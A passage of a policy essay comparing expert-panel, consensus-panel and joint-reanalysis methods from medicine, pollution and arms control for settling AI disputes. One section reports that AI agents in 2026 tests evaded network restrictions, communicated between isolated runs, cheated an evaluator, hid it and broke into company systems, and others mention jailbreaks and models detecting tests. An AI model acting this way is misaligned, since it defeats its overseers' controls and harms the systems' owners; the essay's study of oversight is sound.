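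*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) evaluated the result for the research arm of the federal courts. Pointer first appointed six people to find the experts. The six spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months and spent about half their time looking for conflicts of interest. They excluded anyone who had done research on implants or taken a public position, which ruled out many of the people who knew the subject best. Toxicologists were especially hard to find because so many had worked for the manufacturers. One candidate said on the telephone that he had no conflict, but when asked to sign a form, he revealed that a defendant had paid him a five-figure sum for testimony six months earlier.

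The search produced an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist, all of whom had declined at least once. Pointer asked them whether existing research gave a reliable and reasonable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen certain diseases, and whether other qualified experts could legitimately disagree with their answer. The second question was good because it let the panel tell the court how firmly the field supported its view. The standard of proof was less clear. Pointer told the members to use the standard of their own fields, and one of the women's lawyers objected that this was stricter than the more-likely-than-not rule a jury would apply.

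The panel reported in November 1998 that there was no reliable basis for the claim that implants cause these diseases. Later independent reviews reached conclusions consistent with the panel's. The process took three years, although most members thought a year would have been enough with firmer deadlines. The parties had sent them more than ten metres of documents. The panel cost about $940,000, and the lawyers who represented its members cost at least another $1.16 million, largely because the parties could question the members under oath.

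During that questioning, the women's lawyers discovered that one member had solicited money from manufacturers for a professional conference unrelated to implants. The member had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another, and had received $750 from a defendant for attending a half-day meeting. A statistician who helped this member was doing work funded by a foreign subsidiary of the same company. The lawyers asked Pointer to remove all four members and withdraw the report. He refused because he found no effect on the work and his own instructions had been unclear. According to the form, members were supposed to report new conflicts to the selection committee, which no longer existed, and nobody had checked the panel's assistants.

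The sums were small and the other three members had reached the same conclusion, so the incident is weak evidence that the finding was wrong, but it gave the losing side something to tell the press. Pointer's defence of his rules was also reasonable. He had deliberately allowed members to have unrelated dealings with drug companies because a complete ban would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics.

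The report was influential but not binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Wars of ‘Expert Witnesses’ May Be Headed for a Truce* explains that jurors could accept or reject the panel's conclusion like any other testimony. Judges cited the report when they excluded experts who blamed silicone for disease, and Pointer saw the settlement value of such claims fall, although cases kept settling at about the same rate. One federal judge did not let a jury hear the findings, and the jury returned a $10 million verdict that contradicted them. The judge later overturned the verdict for lack of reliable evidence. The videotaped testimony, which Pointer had meant to be the panel's main product, was still unedited in March 2001, when most of the cases were over.

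A smaller panel in Oregon worked much faster. Judge Robert Jones had about 70 implant cases and wanted advice on whether the women's experts were reliable enough to testify. His cousin, a biochemist, listed about 75 possible advisers and narrowed the list to 31. Most of the state's rheumatologists had disqualified themselves by endorsing a newspaper article that declared implants safe, and no local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, so a biochemist served instead. The four advisers reported within about four months, and the process cost $76,000 in total. Jones excluded the women's evidence, although his epidemiologist had largely accepted the methods of their epidemiologists. Lawyers on both sides complained that they had little say in choosing the advisers, and the advisers complained about vague instructions and too little time.

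### Hearing opposing experts together

Judges can also hear the parties' own experts together, a practice called concurrent evidence that is common in Australian courts. The experts on one subject testify at the same time, answer the judge's questions and comment on each other's answers. This is quicker to arrange than a neutral panel because nobody has to find independent experts.

Both implant panels used parts of this approach. Jones gave each scientific field its own day. The women's experts went first, then the manufacturers', and Jones and his advisers questioned them. He allowed no questions about bias or funding. Pointer's panel met the parties' experts for two days of presentations and informal discussion. A manufacturers' lawyer told Hooper and colleagues that the experts were more candid in front of their peers and admitted things they would not normally have conceded before trial.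 This is plausible, because an expert who exaggerates to other specialists risks his reputation. But it is one lawyer's impression, and his side had won. Hooper and colleagues found that participants generally judged the procedures by whether the results had helped them.

In an AI dispute, a regulator could put the company's safety researchers and the government's testers in one room with a neutral chair. In June 2026, such a meeting might have established within a day whether Anthropic and the officials were describing the same jailbreak. It would have been less useful for determining what the jailbreak could do, since neither side had published a test that showed this.

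### What an advance promise changes

A developer and a regulator are most likely to agree to accept an expert panel's finding while both think they may win. If the developer puts the chance of a finding against it at 20% and the regulator puts it at 80%, each expects to gain from the panel. Once the panel has reported, the loser no longer has that reason to agree. Both sides would have to disclose any private tests before agreeing, because this approach works only if neither already knows the answer.

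DuPont's promise prevented thousands of separate trials over whether PFOA can cause kidney cancer. It also protected the company, because residents with about 50 other conditions could not bring their own experts to court. The implant and aspartame cases had no such promise, so the women's lawyers had a strong reason to attack the implant panel and ask Pointer to discard its report, and the FDA's commissioner was free to overrule the board that had blocked aspartame. The implant panel's findings still influenced many judges, even though they were not binding. But that influence depended on the report being clear and unanimous, and a divided panel would probably have given each side something to quote.

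The C8 settlement's finality also had a drawback, because residents could not reopen a claim even if later research proved them right. That may be tolerable when a company pays for water treatment and medical monitoring in return, but it would be reckless to promise permanent approval of an AI system whose users keep discovering new ways to misuse it. A promise in an AI dispute should therefore cover one claim about one version of a system, and lapse if someone produces evidence of a kind the parties have specified. For the jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic could have promised to keep the model offline if a panel found that the technique unlocked abilities specific to Mythos 5, and the government could have promised to lift its order within two days if the panel found that it did not. They would also have needed to agree on what to do if the panel could not tell.

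### Fit to AI disputes

The shortage of independent experts would probably be worse in AI than it was in toxicology. Many people with direct experience of frontier models work or used to work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for funding or access. Government testers may instead answer to the officials whose decision is in dispute. A rule as strict as the one Pointer's selection committee applied could produce a panel of capable scientists who have never tested a frontier model.

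One possible way around this is to follow the C8 panel, which resembled Kantrowitz's idea of taking judges from neighbouring fields. Its members were experts in designing studies, and other people drew the blood and ran the laboratories. An AI panel could likewise design the test and interpret the results while technical staff from both sides carried it out under observation. Some ties would still be unavoidable. A side that accepts a candidate after seeing their shares, grants, past employment and free access to models will find it harder to complain about those ties later. Assistants should make the same disclosures, and a named person should handle conflicts of interest that arise during the work.

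The C8 panel took seven years, the national implant panel three years and the Oregon panel four months. Knutsen's *Science-Policy Disputes* (2001) cites a 1991 remark that computer technology changes massively every five to six months, and AI developers now replace models at a similar pace. Even four months would often be too long for a dispute about a single model. But an AI panel could avoid much of the delay. Pointer's committee spent six months finding members, and a developer and a regulator could do this work before any dispute arises. One implant panellist recommended keeping a roster of experts already cleared of conflicts of interest. Collecting health data was also slow, and most tests of a model have no equally slow step.

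Even findings made quickly would go out of date, because developers keep changing their systems. The parties could agree that a finding also applies to later versions unless the developer shows a relevant difference. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows what has changed.

This procedure is least suited to questions about future harm. The C8 panel could count people who had fallen ill, but an unprecedented AI catastrophe has no past cases to count, as with the reactor accidents Weinberg discussed. A panel asked to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe would mostly be reporting its members' opinions. The more-likely-than-not standard would also mislead, because a panel that saw a 5% chance of a model helping to cause mass deaths would have to answer no, although few governments would ignore a risk that large.

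A panel could still answer narrower questions, such as whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task more than a search engine does, or how often a jailbreak works in a fixed number of attempts. For other questions, it could use Pointer's question about legitimate disagreement and report how widely qualified experts differ and which assumptions divide them.

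## Consensus panels

A consensus panel is a larger body of experts that reviews the evidence and issues one agreed statement. It usually serves many readers, and nobody promises beforehand to accept its answer, whereas DuPont and its neighbours did promise to accept the C8 panel's. In the jury design, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used from 1977 to 2013, people without a stake in the question listened to experts for two days and wrote a statement overnight. In the assessment design, best known from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the experts write the report themselves over several years, and governments approve its summary line by line. The two international panels on AI resemble the IPCC but leave out government approval.

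### The NIH conferences

The NIH, which funds much of American medical research, started the conferences to get sound results into practice sooner. Its staff and a planning committee first set a few questions, such as who benefits from a treatment and what its risks are. They then picked about a dozen panellists, mostly doctors and statisticians but often including a member of the public. None could work for the federal health department or have taken a public position on the issue.

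Specialists presented their evidence in open session for about a day and a half, and the audience could question them. The panel wrote its statement that night. The next morning the chair read the draft aloud, the audience objected, and the panel revised the text and met the press that afternoon. In later years the panellists also received a systematic review of the research in advance. As in Kantrowitz's science court, the judges were separate from the experts, but no advocates cross-examined the experts. The overnight deadline prevented the kind of delay that affected the breast implant panel, but people who must agree by morning are likely to leave out whatever they still dispute.

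The best-known evaluation, which Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1987, found little effect on medical practice. They compared patients' records at ten hospitals in Washington State before and after several conferences on subjects such as breast cancer surgery and caesarean births. The conferences had reached many of the doctors they were meant for, but most of those doctors had not changed how they practised.

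A later case was more encouraging. Trials since 1972 had shown that steroids given before a premature birth help the baby's lungs, but most eligible mothers did not get them. In 1994 an NIH panel issued a statement endorsing the treatment. Laura Leviton and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 27 hospitals, published in 1999. In hospitals that received the statement in the ordinary way, use rose from 33% to 58% of eligible patients. In hospitals that also ran an active campaign, it rose from 33% to 68%. The campaign therefore added about ten percentage points, but the trial could not measure how much of the other 25 points came from the statement, because every hospital received it.

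These results are less relevant to AI because the NIH had to persuade thousands of doctors, whereas a single regulator can act on a finding as soon as it appears. The mammography panel is a closer parallel because a government body had to decide whether to follow the experts.

### Mammograms for women in their forties

By the mid-1990s doctors broadly agreed that regular mammograms save lives among women over 50. The evidence for women in their forties was weaker, and the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, had stopped recommending routine screening for them in 1993. New Swedish results then looked more favourable to screening them, so the institute's director, Richard Klausner, asked for a consensus conference.

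A panel of twelve, chaired by the epidemiologist Leon Gordis, met in January 1997 and heard from thirty-two experts. The panel concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties and that each woman should decide for herself. Radiologists in the audience were furious, and Klausner said he was shocked. Two panellists later wrote a minority report in favour of screening.

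The Senate voted 98 to 0 in February for a non-binding resolution urging the institute's advisory board to support screening, and Gordis had to defend his panel at a Senate hearing. In March the board voted 17 to 1 to recommend a mammogram every one or two years for women in their forties, and the institute adopted the advice. No major new trial appeared in the two months between the panel's finding and its reversal.

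The two sides disagreed less about the measurements than the uproar suggested. In pooled results from eight trials, screening reduced breast cancer deaths by about 18%. But few women die of breast cancer in their forties, so that reduction means few lives saved. In a large British trial published in 2020, screening from the age of 40 prevented roughly one death for every thousand women screened. Many of the others have false alarms, further tests and sometimes unnecessary treatment. Whether the benefit justifies these harms is a judgement, and expert bodies have repeatedly changed their advice. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force left the choice to women in their forties and their doctors, and in 2024 it recommended screening for all women from 40.

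The panel would have been easier to defend if it had reported the expected benefits and harms and left the recommendation to the institute, as Kantrowitz wanted his judges to do. This might not have been enough, since some radiologists also rejected its reading of the trials. But senators could call a recommendation heartless much more easily than an estimate of benefits and harms. An AI panel that declares a model "safe enough to release" would be just as open to political attack.

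### The climate panel's procedure

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate experts, and a committee of elected scientists chooses the authors. The authors assess the published literature and send drafts for review, first to other experts and then to both experts and governments. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 works and dealt with about 78,000 review comments.

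The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports its certainty on two scales, confidence and likelihood. For confidence, it rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high, so readers can tell a finding that rests on a few consistent studies from one that rests on many conflicting ones. It then combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Where it can estimate a probability, it uses terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%.

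Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. Delegates decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. In 2014 delegates could not agree on figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, so the summary on cutting emissions appeared without them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call this line-by-line approval the climate panel's sharpest independence problem.

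It also has an advantage, because a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it at the next negotiation. A developer and a regulator could get the same benefit by approving a summary together. But a developer with a veto could remove the most important finding, so the experts would need the right to publish the full text regardless.

### Two panels on AI

The governments that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two shorter updates that autumn, and the second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory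 panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They make no specific policy recommendations (Australian government, *International AI safety report 2026*).

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* states that the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The advisory panel advises the chair, and governments do not vote on the text line by line.

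The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, include no more than two people of any nationality, and must disclose conflicts of interest. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two AI panels are less independent of each other than their separate mandates suggest. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). US opposition limits the panel's influence where it might matter most, because the US government is the regulator that took Fable 5 offline.

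The UN panel must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military, and it may add shorter briefs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a first brief on 21 September. In its July announcement, it promised a first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report does not identify which members objected to what.

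### What they say about losing control

Experts disagree strongly about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, said that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The February 2026 edition judged that current systems still lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones.

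A real incident followed a few months later. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the page introducing *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

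The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It found that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It also declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Its definition could cover both a brief episode in a test and a permanent takeover, so experts who seem to disagree about "loss of control" may have different events in mind.

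The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less clear about the cause. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls neglected basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation". It then describes a graver concern, that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) say they think the brief puts far too much weight on the second explanation. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical choice. They want governments to hold the company liable instead of treating its conduct as a technical mystery.

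Both explanations could be true, because a secure network would have contained the agents and differently trained agents might not have tried to get out. To help separate the two, testers could give the same agents a similar task that they can complete honestly, and give other companies' agents the original task. If only OpenAI's agents cheated, and did so even when they had an honest option, their training would be the more likely cause. If every company's agents cheated in the original task and none did in the task they could complete honestly, the setup would be the more likely cause. The UN panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the testing organisation METR and wider research, which gave it enough evidence for a useful warning but not for a ruling on the cause.

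### Dissent, caution and delay

Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the UN panel had "smoothed" its disagreements, although its mandate requires it to document them. They want the panel to publish what counts as consensus, how it treats minority views and how confident it is in each finding. Their criticism deserves weight, but it is not entirely disinterested, because one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

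Smoothing can affect even a definition, because a definition that 40 people can accept will tend to lose whatever any of them dislikes. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. But as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's report also attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so it did not overlook human responsibility altogether.

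On economics, the UN panel showed that a consensus text can present disagreement well, giving both its size and its source. The panel reports some forecasts that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, others that it will raise output by 5% to 7%, and one scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also explains that the experts in one large survey disagree mostly about how the economy would absorb AI and much less about how fast AI will advance.

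Its treatment of catastrophe is much less informative. If half of a panel put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and half at 10%, "experts disagree" would be a fair summary. It would be equally fair if the estimates were 10% and 60%, but a government should respond very differently to the two cases. The panel could publish its members' individual estimates without claiming that any of them is reliable. Structured forecasts of AI risk do something similar.

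Critics also expect consensus to drift towards caution, and the climate panel's 2007 report is a good example. It projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because the panel thought nobody understood it well enough to model. The report stated the omission, yet many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. The 2021 report handled the problem better. It gave a likely range with an upper end of about one metre, and added that the panel could not rule out nearly two metres under very high emissions. AI panels could likewise report a badly understood danger separately from their central finding.

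Consensus panels are not always cautious, however. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also contained the false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In its press release on the OpenAI incident, the UN panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much bolder than its brief, where it declined to estimate the risk. A government that reads only the press release may think the experts are more certain than they are.

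Delay is the most serious objection to using consensus panels for AI. The NIH panel endorsed steroids 22 years after the first important trial, and a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. An annual report is much faster, but still slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows between 3.3-fold (2^(12/7)) and eightfold (2^(12/4)) before the next annual report. The panel also reported that agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks, and warned that newer models had probably already overtaken these results.

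Short briefs partly address the slowness of consensus panels. The UN panel published its first brief about two months after the OpenAI agents' activity ended, which is quick for 40 people on several continents. It met that pace by issuing an "advance unedited version" and relying on investigations that others had finished. Two months would still have been too slow to inform a decision about the controls on Fable 5 while they were in force, because they lasted only 18 days.

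### Which AI disputes a panel can settle

These panels are most useful for establishing the general state of the evidence, for example that models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, or that people can remove the safeguards from models they download. Neither claim depends on one company's secrets, and a developer that denied either would have to explain why dozens of experts from many countries disagree with it. A panel's finding could also narrow a particular dispute. The UN panel judges that even companies that keep full control of their models cannot yet prevent misuse adequately. If Anthropic and the government had both accepted that in June 2026, they could have discussed how much harm this jailbreak could do instead of arguing about whether Fable 5's filters were perfect.

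A consensus panel could not have answered that second question. The UN panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and no research on Amazon's technique had been published. The panel also cannot make a company hand over a model or a government reveal its evidence. It notes that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel relies on evidence from developers for its own claims about what AI can do, and does not explain how it corrects for that reliance.

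A general finding also can't settle a current claim about one model, because someone has to get access to that model and test it. If an official cited the evidence that some models deceive their testers to dismiss every clean test of a new one, no result could ever count in the developer's favour. A developer could make the opposite mistake by citing a panel's finding that severe loss of control has never happened as proof that its latest agent is harmless.

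## Joint reanalysis and joint experiments

A consensus panel reviews existing evidence, but if a developer and a regulator dispute a measurement itself, someone has to check the original data or measure again. American air-pollution researchers have checked original data through an institute that the government and vehicle makers jointly fund. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests.

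### A research institute with two funders

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other and produced "dueling, defensive science", according to Greenbaum's *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). To get research that both sides could trust, the EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, in 1980. The EPA typically pays half of its core budget and the industry pays the rest. *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 vehicle and engine makers, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. The public share is modest: the EPA's grant for 2015–2020 was $25 million, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018), or about $5 million a year, which is half of CAISI's annual budget.

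The funders agree on the members of HEI's board and comment on its research plan every five years, but otherwise have no say. The board appoints a research committee, which chooses studies by open competition, and a separate review committee, which publishes a critique alongside each final report. HEI publishes results whichever side they favour. It takes no policy positions, because its board fears that people would read later findings as support for a position HEI had already taken.

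Greenbaum was running HEI when he gave this description, but the rules are specific enough for outsiders to check. The institute was slow to produce results. Six years after its founding, it had completed four projects and had 49 under way, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Half its money also depends on politics. The Daily Climate's *Trump administration moves to shut down EPA science office* describes the closure of EPA's research office, one of HEI's listed sponsors. However, HigherGov, a database of federal grants, lists an EPA award towards HEI's plan for 2025–2030.

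### Why industry disputed the Six Cities study

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, during which 1,430 of them died. After adjusting for smoking, weight, education and exposure to dust at work, they found that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest. The air in Steubenville held 29.6 micrograms of fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometres across) per cubic metre, against 11.0 in Portage. A much larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers, published in 1995, found that the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted of 50 cities than in the least polluted.

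EPA relied partly on these two studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles. The limits could be expensive, especially for power companies that burned fossil fuels, and industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the original data. Scientific critics said the researchers might not have adjusted enough for smoking or lack of exercise, and had measured pollution for only a few of the relevant years. They also objected that the Six Cities study used a single average for each city's air, so its comparison rested on only six pollution figures.

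Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and did not want to release their records. In April 1997 one of its deans asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis instead, and the American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include its own study.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports that the institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. The board excluded anyone affiliated with the original studies but accepted people who had spoken publicly about the proposed limits, unless the content or tone of their statements suggested a conflict. One member, Suresh Moolgavkar, had published criticism of the evidence in 1994 and 1996. Another, Leon Gordis, had chaired the mammography panel a few months earlier. An advisory board that included scientists from General Motors, Mobil, EPA and the American Lung Association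 commented on the questions and the plan. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis, and the nine experts chose one from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 the original researchers, Krewski's team, the expert panel and HEI signed an agreement on the data. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of their records. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility, could not pass records to anyone else without written consent, and had to return or dispose of every copy at the end. HEI's reviewers could see the records under confidentiality agreements. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the reanalysis. This arrangement protected the participants and let people outside Harvard see everything Harvard still had.

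### The audit and the new calculations

Krewski's team published its plan for comment before starting. Auditors then drew 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates at random from each study and traced them back to the source. If 5% of the records had been wrong, the chance of finding no error in 250 would have been 0.95^250, or about three in a million.

The auditors found that a programming mistake had cut about 1% of the follow-up time from the Six Cities study, mostly in two of the less polluted cities. In the Cancer Society study, programming errors had left out 5,421 deaths among women, and including them slightly raised the estimated risk. Harvard's original database of air measurements no longer existed, so the auditors could not reproduce the rules for discarding readings. The Cancer Society had no raw air measurements, so the team assembled a new set from government records.

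The table gives the main results as risk ratios, which divide the death rate in the most polluted city by the rate in the least polluted. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Analysis of deaths from all causes | Original | Reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six Cities, same method | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.28 (1.10–1.48) |
| Cancer Society, same method | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.18 (1.10–1.27) |
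| Six Cities, allowing for falling pollution | – | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) |
| Cancer Society, adding sulphur dioxide | – | 1.03 (0.95–1.13) |

The results in the first two rows answered the suspicion that Harvard or the Cancer Society had miscalculated. They are not new evidence that particles kill, because the team studied the same people with the same method, so any hidden bias in the original studies would have carried over.

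The other tests were more informative. Krewski's team adjusted for exercise, marital status, lung function and two new measures of how dirty or dangerous people's jobs were, and the estimates barely moved, which dealt with several of the critics' specific objections. But when the team adjusted for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the excess risk dropped by about half. In the Cancer Society data, adjusting for sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning coal and oil, nearly eliminated the link between particles and deaths from all causes. The link to deaths from heart and lung disease weakened but remained. The risk ratio also fell with education, from 1.35 among people who had not finished high school to 1.06 among those who had studied beyond it.

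The Health Effects Institute concluded that the reanalysis had not substantively altered the original findings, but that more than one pollutant might be responsible. This conclusion fairly summarises most of the tests, but the sulphur dioxide result was less reassuring than it suggests. Pollutants from the same chimneys rise and fall together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of another in a statistical model. The reviewers also warned that the most elaborate adjustments might have removed part of a real effect.

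The work cost $899,046, less than half the combined cost of the national breast implant panel and its members' lawyers. It took two years, after 15 months spent choosing people and negotiating access.

### What each side did next

EPA kept its limit and later tightened it, from an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Industry groups led by the American Trucking Associations continued their lawsuit against the 1997 standards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when setting such standards, and a lower court rejected the remaining challenges in 2002.

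Krewski and his colleague Richard Burnett joined two of the original investigators on a follow-up of the Cancer Society study (Pope, Burnett and colleagues). A further HEI analysis in 2009 again confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). Moolgavkar was not persuaded. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012) recounts his arguments from 2005 and 2007 that the usual statistical models might not adjust properly for other risks, that harm might not rise in a straight line with pollution, and that there were few observations at or below the current limits.

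The complaint about confidentiality also came back, with opponents of EPA's rules calling the Harvard work "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes aggressive scrutiny over this from Congress and from EPA itself. In January 2021 EPA issued a rule giving less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public, and a court threw it out within weeks. An outside team had already checked the data in detail, but people who wanted to examine the records themselves, or wanted EPA to stop relying on them, had little reason to be satisfied with that.

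The conflict probably continued partly because HEI's industrial funders were mostly vehicle makers, while power companies and others bore much of the cost of cleaner air. The companies with the most to lose had not helped choose HEI's board, and nobody had promised to accept the result.

### Does more research make a dispute worse?

Sarewitz (2004) would have predicted much of this. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, he argues that nature is so complex that each side can find legitimate facts to support its position, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". More research gives each side more facts to choose from. Scientists' disciplines also shape which facts they consider important. In a dispute over engineered genes in Mexican maize, for example, a plant geneticist dismissed a study as worthless because of its laboratory methods, while an ecologist saw the same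 flaws but thought the main finding was well supported. Sarewitz concludes that people must settle the underlying conflict of values through politics before science can help.

Sarewitz's main example is the 2000 presidential election in Florida. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes out of almost six million, but more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because machines read them as blank or as having too many votes. A newspaper's later recount showed that either candidate could have won, depending on which marks counted as a vote. The Supreme Court ended the dispute 36 days after the election, and Sarewitz doubts that any team of experts could have done so.

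The Six Cities case partly supports him. In the reanalysis, the same team did competent work that produced both a confirmed risk ratio of 1.28, which helped EPA, and the sulphur dioxide result, which helped its opponents. The law also turned a conflict over money into one over science. Because EPA is not allowed to consider costs, a company that thinks a standard is too expensive has to argue that the health evidence is too weak.

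But the later dispute also raised different questions. The audit made it hard to claim that Harvard had miscounted, and the new tests weakened the objections about exercise and jobs. Moolgavkar's later criticisms were mostly about lower levels of pollution and the shape of the curve, which were harder questions that remained open. The conflict had moved further by November 2025, when EPA, now under the Trump administration, asked a federal appeals court to cancel its own 2024 limit. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) reports that EPA and the industry challengers argued that the agency had skipped a required full review and ignored costs. The challengers also called the evidence insufficient, though Vargas mentions no challenge to Harvard's arithmetic. The court rejected all of these arguments in June 2026.

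So the research did not end the controversy, but it removed some bad arguments, a benefit Sarewitz's account tends to undervalue. His Florida example is also unusual, because the number of doubtful ballots was more than 300 times the margin. A count can settle a dispute when the gap between the two sides is much larger than the counting error, especially if the sides have already agreed what the number will mean. The nuclear powers were closer to that position in the 1980s.

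### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Starting in 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

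American scientists could not measure Soviet explosions directly. They recorded the seismic waves at distant stations, calculated a magnitude *m*, and inferred the yield *Y* in kilotons from a formula:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock around the explosion and on the deeper rock the waves travel through. The Nevada test site lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the signal well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a larger magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada.

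For Nevada, the seismologist John Murphy published *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 in 1981. For the Soviet site, Frode Ringdal and colleagues used *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 in a 1992 study. Suppose stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. With the Nevada constants:

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so *Y* ≈ 490 kilotons

With the constants for the Soviet site:

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so *Y* ≈ 158 kilotons

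The same reading could indicate either a flagrant violation or a test very close to the limit, depending on the rock. Officials knew this and corrected for it, so nobody seriously proposed the uncorrected figure of 490 kilotons, but they disagreed about the size of the correction. A 150-kiloton test would register a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan, and much of the argument was about how much of that 0.4 difference to allow for.

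Even with the right constants, an error of 0.1 in a single magnitude reading changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.36 (10^(0.1/0.75)). A country that always tested at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would seem to break it about half the time.

Calibration would have helped, and the treaty required each country to share the yields of some past tests and details of its geology. But this requirement took effect only on ratification. Partly because it lacked these data, the Reagan administration considered the treaty impossible to verify and did not want to ratify it.

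### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments agreed in 1987 to measure one explosion at each other's test site, both with planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. They held the first test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries worked at both sites.

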